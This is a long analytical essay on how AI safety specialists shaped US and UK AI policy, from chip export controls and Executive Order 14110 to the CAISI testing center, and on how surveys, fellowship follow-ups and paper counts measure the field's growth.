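The argument that someone else would take the job anyway works better for an individual researcher than for the field as a whole. A researcher who turns down a job at OpenAI probably leaves it to someone slightly less worried about the risks, and the company loses little speed or reputation. But if every safety researcher refused, the companies would have more trouble making their models reliable and presenting themselves as responsible.

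Anthropic's founders can't claim they were so replaceable, and their company became one of the leaders. They have to show that the improvements they brought about at other companies outweigh the faster race. The promise to admit evaluators is some evidence in their favor, since OpenAI matched it the same day. But two months later, OpenAI had delivered much less than it promised.

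## What safety specialists changed inside governments

No American law required OpenAI to admit evaluators, so it could give them less than Altman had promised. Governments can write such laws. Since 2021, several people from research groups concerned with AI risk have held official posts in Washington and London. Their posts and dates are public, but most of the advice they gave is not, so claims about their influence often rest on what they or their critics said later.

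### From a Georgetown think tank to the White House

Jason Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Between March 2021 and June 2022 he held several senior posts in President Joe Biden's White House. Government records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that he hired Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help write AI policy. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

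Critics object to the money behind CSET. Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's budget. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that large AI companies were using such hiring to shape policy from inside the government to suit themselves.

The records show only who hired Buchanan and who paid him. Because the government reimbursed Georgetown, CSET's donors weren't covering his White House salary. The Examiner reports no instruction to him from Moskovitz or Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep controls on chip exports, which Buchanan had worked on, but that doesn't show the company had asked for them. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff."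 He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

### The chip controls of October 2022

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the United States and a few allies make much of the equipment needed to produce them. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department used that position to restrict exports to China. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) sets out the rules. Exporters now needed a license to sell China certain high-performance chips, or to supply its supercomputers and most advanced chip factories, and officials would normally refuse one if the factory was Chinese-owned. Americans also needed a license to help those factories develop or make advanced chips.

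Matheny was involved early. Alan Estevez took charge of export controls at the Commerce Department in the spring of 2022. In WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, he recalls a breakfast at which Matheny and another White House official, Tarun Chhabra, told him they were planning something big and would need his help. The plan seems to have started in the White House rather than at Commerce, which issued the rules. But Matheny left four months before the rules came out, so others must have been able to finish the work without him.

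Saif Khan may have been one of those others. CSET's page *Saif Khan* lists his research there on how much leverage the United States and its allies had over chipmaking. He later worked on chips and AI at the National Security Council and then advised the Commerce Secretary, according to IFP's page *Saif Khan*.

Officials with no interest in AI safety also had reasons to restrict chip exports. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) calls Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, an architect of the controls. In September 2022, Sullivan said the country needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI (CSIS, *Where the Chips Fall*). *Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025) treats the controls as an escalation of the trade war that began in Trump's first term. When the Commerce Department announced the controls, it cited weapons, military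 planning and human rights abuses, and didn't mention AI escaping human control.

ChatGPT can't have prompted the chip controls, because OpenAI released it nearly two months later. The Council on Foreign Relations conversation *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* credits the administration with foresight. AI companies already expected models to keep improving as developers added data and computing power, but many people outside the companies did not. The specialists were probably hardest to replace here. Without them, the United States would very likely have tightened restrictions on Chinese chipmaking anyway, but it might have taken longer to single out the chips used for AI.

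Whether the controls made AI safer is disputed. They may have slowed one group of developers, or they may have made both countries more determined to win. China responded with its own restrictions on critical minerals.

### RAND and Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered much more than catastrophic risk, including privacy, discrimination and jobs (AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). Its fourth section mattered most to the AI safety field because it required companies training the largest models to report to the government, including on their safety tests.

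By then Matheny was running the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes him telling an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the next week. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.

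In a letter to Matheny, Cruz argued that RAND had gone beyond providing information (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4 of the order. RAND's spokesperson said it had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND official Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee.

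That match doesn't prove that Alstott influenced the order, because he may have been recommending measures that he knew officials favored. He testified on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order, when officials had presumably drafted much of it. Cruz inferred his larger claim, that the order was a plan to control speech and protect established AI companies, from RAND's donors, contracts and personal connections.

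Buchanan, by then the White House's special adviser on AI, described other origins for the order in a public interview, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He said the order had made much of an earlier "AI Bill of Rights" concrete, and he credited that document to Alondra Nelson and her colleagues at the White House science office. He also said the government moved much faster when Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, cared about something.

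Several people could have supplied text for section 4 of the order, and RAND evidently supplied some. Someone in the White House also had to recognize which proposals were sound and get other departments to accept them. Buchanan was well placed to do both because he worked in Zients's office. After ChatGPT, the White House would probably have issued some order on AI whoever held his job, but the reporting rule for the largest models probably depended more on people like him and Alstott.

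### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service tries to supply more such people. It trains fellows with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Congress, federal departments and think tanks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found others in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures, another foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million in 2023.

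According to Horizon's own profiles, two fellows worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the bureau that administers them. The evidence on legislation is weaker. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it.

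Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies their funders care about. Horizon answered that it does "not take or advance particular policy positions" or screen applicants for ideology, and that host offices decide what fellows work on. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

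Horizon's reply addresses the charge that donors instruct its fellows, but a program can also influence policy through the subjects its fellows know well. An office with a fellow who understands chips will find it easier to write a bill about chips. The office has to want that help, which limits how much of the bill anyone can credit to Horizon.

*Horizon Institute for Public Service*, by the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, claims that every fellow who finished the program stayed in policy or public service. But people who apply to such a program probably wanted that career already.

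### Britain's taskforce and institute

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, argued in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 that companies were racing toward "God-like" AI and had to slow down. In June the British government made him chair of a new taskforce on advanced AI models. That autumn the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

The government announced the taskforce, with an initial £100 million, before it chose Hogarth as chair, so the institute did not originate with his essay. The essay may have got him the job, and his most plausible influence was on what the taskforce did next. The original plan was partly to build up Britain's own AI capabilities, and a chair with different interests could have spent much of the money on that. Hogarth wanted research on safety and could recruit people who would not usually have considered the civil service.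 But ministers were also preparing a summit on AI safety, so another chair would have faced some pressure to focus on safety too.

Jade Leung, who had helped found the research organization GovAI and had worked on governance at OpenAI, was one of the specialists who joined. She became the institute's chief technology officer and later also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she played "a leading role" in establishing the institute and helped build its technical research and program of work.

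A tribute to a departing official is weak evidence of what she changed, but the claim is plausible. The institute's access to models depends on having staff the companies respect, and someone had to hire the first of them and decide what they would test. Leung's influence as an adviser is much harder to trace because her advice was private. The AI minister also credited her with an AI deal with Ukraine and with sites for data centers, so AI safety was only part of her work.

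Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. Because she didn't leave over a dispute, the institute's later performance should help show how much it depended on her, although she stayed on as vice-chair.

### The order's revocation

Advisers close to a president can produce an executive order in months without winning a vote, but the next president can cancel it in a day. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A RAND paper quoted in Cruz's letter had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and had urged Congress to consider something more permanent.

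In the CSIS interview, six weeks before the revocation, Buchanan predicted "far more continuity than not" because he thought the main ideas weren't particularly partisan. The testing center was the part that lasted, though the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after reaching agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025).

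In May 2026 CAISI announced testing partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations (Goldman 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Its director had been in the job for about a week, so the staff must have done most of the groundwork for the partnerships before he arrived.

### Four days at the head of CAISI

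That director replaced Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic whom the Commerce Department picked to lead CAISI in April 2026. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

Accounts of Burns's removal differ. MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that the White House acted once it realized he had worked for Anthropic. Goldman notes that unnamed officials told reporters nobody had informed them of the appointment. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Officials who felt bypassed might have blocked anyone, but Anthropic was an especially damaging last employer for Burns because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use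 of its technology, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

It was also part of what qualified him. Most people who have worked directly on the most advanced models have worked for a company that builds them, and Anthropic employs many of those who care most about safety. Anthropic had also hired from the Biden administration. Kelly went there after leaving the institute, and ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* introduces Chhabra as the company's head of national security policy. Goldman suggests that such hires may have worsened the company's relations with Trump's team.

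Suspicion of this circle predated the quarrel with Anthropic. When the institute was recruiting the RLHF researcher Paul Christiano under Biden, The Daily Beast published a critical article titled *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*. A field that exerts influence through a small group of people who know each other can lose much of it at once if a government turns against the group. Burns is a single case, though, and nobody has counted the specialists who didn't apply or whom officials quietly passed over.

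His replacement, Chris Fall, had been a science official at the Energy Department in Trump's first term. Fall had no ties to Anthropic, but he too had a short tenure, leaving after three months.

### Mythos and the return of testing

About two weeks after Burns's removal, the administration was considering the kind of oversight it had criticized under Biden. Goldman attributes the change to alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the government was studying an order that would require developers to show such models were safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug."

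The officials who raised the alarm with the White House weren't AI safety specialists. Axios reports in *Inside the White House's AI power center* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took his concerns seriously. David Sacks, who had led the administration's case against regulation, had given up his day-to-day role by then but still had influence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played key roles in persuading Trump not to sign the first version of the order in May.

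CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes a voluntary version that Trump signed in June. It included a request to companies that was not in Biden's order, but they could refuse it.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | Reports on the largest models, including certain safety test results | Access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release |
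| Were companies obliged to comply? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |

The timing strongly suggests that Mythos was the cause. The arguments for testing had been public for years, and the administration had inherited a center that could run the tests, but it didn't consider an order like this until the model appeared. The administration also changed course just after dismissing the one prominent safety researcher it had hired, so it evidently didn't need him to persuade it.

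Earlier work by specialists still shaped how governments responded to the alarm. Officials who wanted models tested could turn to an existing center with trained staff and agreements with developers. Without it, they would probably have needed many more months or left the testing to the companies. Safety concerns also partly shaped the Mythos episode itself. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 organizations because of its hacking abilities, which gave officials a warning before any attack. A less cautious developer might have released it publicly.

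Personal hostility may also explain part of the government's behavior that summer. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Anthropic that led it to take its Mythos and Fable models offline, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blames personality clashes for the breakdown. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic." Hostility may explain Lutnick's controls, but it doesn't explain why CAISI also arranged to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

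The alarm at the top didn't last, and by mid-September Trump was largely dismissing concerns about AI as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). The testing continued, and Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process productive. But the administration has kept its testing framework confidential, and companies don't have to publish the results or say whether they took part. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the testers have changed or delayed any release.

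## Surveys and follow-up studies of people who entered the field

Jason Matheny and Jade Leung could influence governments because they had chosen to work on AI policy years earlier. Case histories usually begin once such people hold important posts. Researchers can study the earlier choice by surveying people about what drew them into the field, and can use follow-up studies to record where a training program's graduates ended up.

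The most detailed surveys come from Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, which has a stake in the answer. One of its teams funds capacity-building, meaning work to increase the number and skill of people in a field. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by one of its grantmakers. The team ran surveys in 2020 and 2023, partly to find out whether its grants had worked.

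### Whom the funder asked in 2020

The 2020 survey was about work to protect the long-term future, which included biosecurity and building the effective altruism movement as well as AI safety. Only people invited by Open Philanthropy could take it. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people with especially promising careers. The test was whether the adviser would give up a one-time donation of $150,000 to their second-favorite organization to keep the person from being shut out of the field.

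Of the 242 people invited, 217 (90%) replied. Each could claim $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. With so few refusals, who declined matters much less than how the 242 were chosen. The advisers could recommend only people they knew, and some of them worked at organizations the survey asked about.

Open Philanthropy found that 44% of respondents had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 15 universities, compared with about 15% in a much broader 2019 survey of effective altruists. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of all the credit respondents gave to local and university groups. Those groups may have been very good, but a sample with so many graduates of a few universities was bound to favor them.

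### How the wording changed the answers

The survey began with an open question. Respondents listed whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and then picked the four most important items. They gave 867 answers, some of which credited their mothers, and most didn't name a particular person or any of the organizations, writings and groups the survey covered.

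In the answers counted, Rose attributes roughly 40% of the credit to organizations, 30% to direct contact with individuals, 15% to books, blogs and other writing, and 10% to groups and online forums. Respondents then rated a list of 34 organizations, writings and groups. This time organizations got 60–70% of the credit, writing 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. Writing's share rose largely because the list left out personal contacts, so fewer categories shared the credit. Shapley values, which divide credit among contributors, also depend on which contributors are included.

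Rankings can depend heavily on whether respondents are prompted. In its own survey, the funder Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among the influences when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. It advised readers to mostly ignore its ranking, since respondents knew who was asking and may have credited it for organizations it had funded. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth also contradicted themselves by naming one organization, book or group in answer to the open question and later ranking a different one above it.

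The foundation also calculated results weighted by how valuable its advisers considered each respondent's career. OpenAI did much better on this measure because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Some of them soon left to found Anthropic. Anyone who thought OpenAI was making AI more dangerous would have chosen very different weights.

Some results held up however the foundation asked its questions. The writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer did well on several measures, and each writer's work had about as much reported influence as some entire organizations. On a score that combined all the ratings, the best of the 34 efforts did about 40 times as well as the worst, and none got more than a tenth of the total. The staff had thought that a few efforts might matter more than 100 times as much as the rest.

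### What 329 people named in 2023

In 2023 the team asked a larger group to name the four most important influences on their current careers, without giving them a list to choose from. The group included employees of AI companies, staff of research and policy organizations, and people early in their careers. The table shows the most common answers from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, and the less common ones that refer to a particular author.

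| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
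| Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky's blog | 5 | 2% |

Overall, 60% of respondents named at least one program or organization that the team was funding.

The seven authors received 106 mentions, but each respondent could give four answers, so one person may account for several mentions. At least 37 respondents named one of the seven, since that many named Yudkowsky, and at most 106 did. That is between 11% and 32% of respondents. Narrowing this range would require the individual answers.

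Even the top of that range is about half the 60% who named a funded program, but this doesn't show that people and institutions recruited twice as many researchers as ideas did. 80,000 Hours publishes articles as well as giving career advice in person, and the table would list a reader persuaded by an article under the organization's name.

People can also get a book through a student group. The essay includes career histories from people who now work on AI safety, though its author admits to some cherry-picking. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organization Apollo Research, got a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* from someone in his first week at university. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, received Ord's *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard, then joined a small student group that met weekly to discuss such risks. If a survey had allowed Wu only one answer,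 he could reasonably have named either the book or the group.

Neel Nanda's account has more steps. At 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky, and through it found the forum LessWrong. He later attended a summer program, made friends in Cambridge's effective altruism group and had a call with 80,000 Hours that made him less of a perfectionist about choosing a career. He nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but did three AI safety internships instead. Anthropic then hired him, and Chris Olah became his mentor. Several of these steps may have been necessary, so if each is credited with what would have been lost without it, the credits could add up to far more than one career.

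Other people described influences that mostly saved them time. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thought her friends at Oxford had led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner, though that led to a summer fellowship. When people are asked for their four most important influences, their answers don't show whether an influence saved them six months or determined their whole career.

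### Who is missing from the surveys

Rose describes the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories." A student who found a group boring or offensive and went into finance was unlikely to be invited to take the survey. Even respondents, who had stayed, were more often negative about organizations and writings linked to the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong, than about others. Yudkowsky's writing probably drove some people away as well as drawing many in, and the survey can accurately count only the second group.

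The 2023 sample was also less systematic. The funder found some respondents through capacity-building organizations, whose users are more likely to name them as influences. In an extreme case of this problem, 61% of respondents to 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey of its own users called it the most influential resource on their careers. In the funder's survey a year later, only 20% listed it among their top four influences. The questions differed, but most of the gap probably comes from who was asked.

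The answers are also getting old. The 2023 survey mainly recorded influences from 2020 to 2022, when people often came to AI safety through effective altruism. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, more people now encounter AI safety directly. Some may have entered the field because of ChatGPT or this year's hacks, without ever joining a student group or reading Bostrom.

### Where fellows went

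MATS, one of the largest AI safety fellowships, pairs fellows with experienced researchers for 12 weeks, and many fellows continue with a longer extension. Several follow-up studies have reported what its fellows did next, and one dataset also covers other programs.

| Follow-up | People covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey, 2024 | 72 alumni, 46% of those asked | 78% were working on alignment |
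| MATS extension follow-up, December 2024 | 18 of 36 fellows | 61% were working full-time on AI safety |
| MATS recruitment post for summer 2026 | 446 fellows over four years | About 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security |
| Dataset of nine fellowships | More than 600 current and former fellows | Around 80% of alumni were still in AI safety |

In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents, or about 56 people, worked on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems do what people intend. MATS had asked roughly 157 alumni, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but alumni with good news probably had more reason to reply.

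The results of the extension follow-up were less encouraging. MATS had selected these fellows twice, first for the main program and again for four more months of research. About five months after the extension, three of the 18 who replied had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them succeeding. A third of the 18 were doing independent research, which often depends on short grants, so people counted as working on AI safety don't always have stable jobs.

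MATS also wrote in its recruitment post that around 10% of its alumni had cofounded AI safety startups, which would be about 45 of its 446 fellows. The post was meant to attract applicants, and it doesn't define safety work or include a method for the 80% figure.

A newer survey, from 2025, received replies from 123 MATS alumni. MATS warns that the sample is heavily skewed toward engaged and successful people, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. The placement figures are also inconsistent. A summary gives the share working at safety organizations as 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort, but no cohort in the accompanying table is below 83%.

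Alumni in the 2025 survey most often said they had gained better skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Better skills can improve a researcher's work in any job, but a stronger résumé may only help them beat other applicants.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports a similar figure, which is partly reassuring because it comes from people's profiles and doesn't depend on who answered a survey. But the paper relies on quick judgments about who counted as working in AI safety, and describes its result as "more directional than a conclusion." More than 10% of the fellows went on to do another fellowship, so several programs could count the same person's later job as a success.

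Critics of capacity-building also ask what kind of work people end up doing. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, apparently from MATS, wrote that eight alumni work in safety for every one who works on making AI more capable. Another argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were products of earlier capacity-building, which would make its record strongly negative. The essay's author replied that anyone who attributes these companies to capacity-building should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent AI catastrophes. Placement rates can't settle this disagreement, because a safety job at any of the three companies counts as a success.

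### Why a high placement rate is not an effect

MATS fellows were strong candidates before they arrived. MATS made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for the summer of 2026 (MATS 2026). A program that picks people with research experience and an interest in AI safety could report that most of them went on to work in the field even if it taught them nothing. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests they were already determined to enter the field. The Horizon fellowship's retention record has the same selection problem.

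Programs usually ask participants what would have happened without the program. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents with a publication thought the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and few people know which other mentor or employer they would have found.

A better comparison is with applicants the program narrowly rejected. Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people and checks 18 months later who is working in AI safety. The figures in the table are invented.

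| Who is compared | Fellows in safety work | Others in safety work | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fellows, with nobody | 80% | None measured | 80 points |
| All fellows, with all rejected applicants | 80% | 15% | 65 points |
| All fellows, with the 25 who just missed | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| The last 25 admitted, with the 25 who just missed | 72% | 60% | 12 points |

Most rejected applicants were weaker or less committed to begin with, so the 65-point gap is largely due to selection. Applicants who were narrowly rejected are much more like the fellows, but the strongest fellows would have had better prospects than they did even without the program. The last comparison is therefore the fairest.

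If each place costs $50,000, the program can report one safety researcher for every $62,500 it spends. If the program raises the share of participants working in safety by only 12 points, each additional researcher costs about $417,000. That may still be a good price, but a donor would want to know which figure applies.

One cohort is too small to give a reliable answer. In the last row, 18 of the 25 fellows and 15 of the 25 near-misses were working in safety. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of 14 percentage points to a gain of 38. With 400 people in each group and the same percentages, it would run from a gain of about 5 points to a gain of about 19, so programs would need to combine their data or wait for several cohorts.

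The comparison works only if luck, more than ability, separates people near the cutoff. MATS's records suggest that luck plays a large part. Depending on the cohort, applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test that had helped predict who got in barely predicted those ratings. These figures cover only people who were admitted, so applications may be better at separating strong candidates from clearly weak ones. But they make it unlikely that the last person admitted was much more able than the first person rejected.

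However, about 26% of MATS's 2026 applicants had applied before, according to its *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Some applicants who narrowly miss a place will get in on a later attempt, and others will join a similar fellowship. Comparing them with accepted applicants therefore measures what a place that year added to what the person would have found elsewhere. Donors considering one program need that figure, but it could make every fellowship look unimportant even if losing all of them would badly hurt the field.

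A program's measured effect also depends on when the follow-up takes place. Suppose a fellow starts a safety job after six months and a similar near-miss applicant starts after two years. A follow-up at 18 months would suggest the program had added a whole safety worker, and one at three years would show no difference. The real gain is a year and a half of work. In MATS's 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. A study that recorded when each person started could measure such gains.

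The comparison is least informative about exceptional fellows. If one founder matters more than the other 99 people in a cohort, the last 25 people admitted may include nobody like that founder. The results would then help a program decide whether to grow from 100 places to 125, but not whether it should exist.

No AI safety fellowship appears to have published a comparison of its fellows with applicants it narrowly rejected. Such a study would not be very expensive, since MATS put about 63 applicants on its waiting list in 2026 and many people's jobs and papers are public. Programs would need to handle applicants' data carefully. They should also decide what counts as safety work before looking at the results, because a loose definition could produce almost any placement rate.

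### Whether someone else would have taken the job

Even a perfect comparison of applicants would not measure how easily employers could have replaced the fellows. If the 12-point effect in the invented example holds for the whole cohort, 12 of the 100 fellows are in safety jobs because of the program. If employers could have filled nine of those jobs with equally good people, the field has gained three researchers.

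In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The interviews suggest that many junior researchers are replaceable. Talented newcomers were arriving faster than organizations could take them on, because there were too few senior researchers to supervise them. Extra money didn't quickly solve this, since each senior researcher could mentor only a few people well. Organizations therefore looked for candidates who needed little supervision.

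Employers still found fellowships useful. The interviewees trusted firsthand experience of working with someone, or a strong reference from a colleague they knew, more than credentials or even publications. A fellowship gives a mentor several months to judge a researcher, which can help an employer avoid a bad hire. Comparing applicants' careers doesn't measure this benefit, which exists even if the fellow would have found a similar job anyway.

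MATS has an interest in showing that programs like its own are needed, although a shortage of supervisors isn't an obvious argument for training more juniors. The interview findings are a summary of impressions, and fewer interviewees came from policy than from technical research. The findings also give reason to doubt that past placement rates will predict future ones. Organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI systems did more of it, and most technical organizations expected people who could start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

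Founders are the clearest exception to the idea that an employer could have hired someone else, because they create jobs that nobody else was competing for. Hobbhahn says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS," where he developed its research plan and met early members of its staff. He also credits a personal grant, people who encouraged him and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital. If he is right about MATS, that one case may matter more than many ordinary placements. But this is a founder's judgment of his own past, and he also needed money and colleagues from outside the program.

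## Counts of papers, grants and organizations

Surveys and follow-up studies cover people the field already knows about, but counts of papers, grants and organizations can also include researchers who never joined a fellowship or answered a funder's questionnaire. A dataset released in July 2026, intended to cover the whole field, lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as foundings, publications and grants, and links them to 129 people and organizations and 18 research directions. Its compiler gave every event a source and a confidence rating, and separately counted preprints, which are papers posted online, often before peer review.

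The event counts are the weakest evidence here. Excluding grants, the dataset has nine events for 2005–2013 and 82 for 2024 to mid-2026. The compiler warns that these numbers reflect how much was recorded, because recent years were searched far more thoroughly. Many recent research milestones came from a series of annual reviews that began only in 2023. In the latest edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the reviewers say they spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. The dataset lists no event for reward modeling, the core of RLHF, after 2017, although OpenAI applied the method to a language model in 2019.

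The number of new organizations has a similar problem. The dataset shows 24 foundings in 2024 and seven in 2025. The tables in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) show a similar drop, but they are hardly independent confirmation, since the dataset's compiler apparently took many of the new organizations from that analysis. The analysis came out before 2025 was over, and small new groups can take a while to get noticed.

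### Counting safety papers

The dataset's most reliable figure for research comes from one combined search that counts each preprint once. It found 351 AI safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, an elevenfold rise, but the result depends on which phrases the compiler searched for.

Two other studies had a language model read the titles and abstracts of papers accepted at leading conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers three machine learning conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers ten, including conferences on language processing and AI ethics. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publications, used a much broader definition in *Still a drop in the bucket*, one that included most work related to AI safety or security.

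| Source | What it counts | Growth | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 dataset | Preprints containing safety phrases | 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025 | Not given |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Papers at three conferences | 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025 | 0.3% to 6.1% of accepted papers |
| Silva | Papers at ten conferences | 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025 | 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers |
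| ETO | About 45,000 articles, 2018–2023 | Up 312% from 2018 to 2023 | About 2% over the period |

The size of the field depends almost entirely on the definition, so any count of safety papers needs a definition alongside it. In newer data for 2019–2024, ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall.

The counts are more consistent on timing. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of safety papers rose from 890 to 2,191 among preprints, from 101 to 370 at the three conferences and from 160 to 580 at the ten. The two conference studies overlap and both used DeepSeek models, so they could share some errors. When Silva reran samples with a model from another family, the two models' results matched for 98% of papers in the first screening, but for only 85% on whether safety or ethics was a main goal. Errors of that size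 could change the totals noticeably, but they are unlikely to have produced the more than threefold rise at the conferences in one year.

### Who wrote the additional papers

Most of the growth in safety papers came from outside the organizations that AI safety donors usually fund. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* checked affiliations and acknowledgments against a list of safety organizations, fellowships and funders. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a connection to one of them. In 2026, before the year's last conference, 150 of 954 did, so 800 of the 945 additional papers (85%) had no recorded connection. The search probably missed about a tenth of affiliations, which would not change the result much.

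Staff numbers are consistent with this. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that full-time technical staff at safety organizations doubled from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025. Over the same three years, safety papers at the three conferences rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. The staff figures are rough guesses from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and the later estimate covers more organizations. Commenters also thought the analysis undercounted safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Still, no plausible correction to the staff figures would close the gap between the two growth rates.

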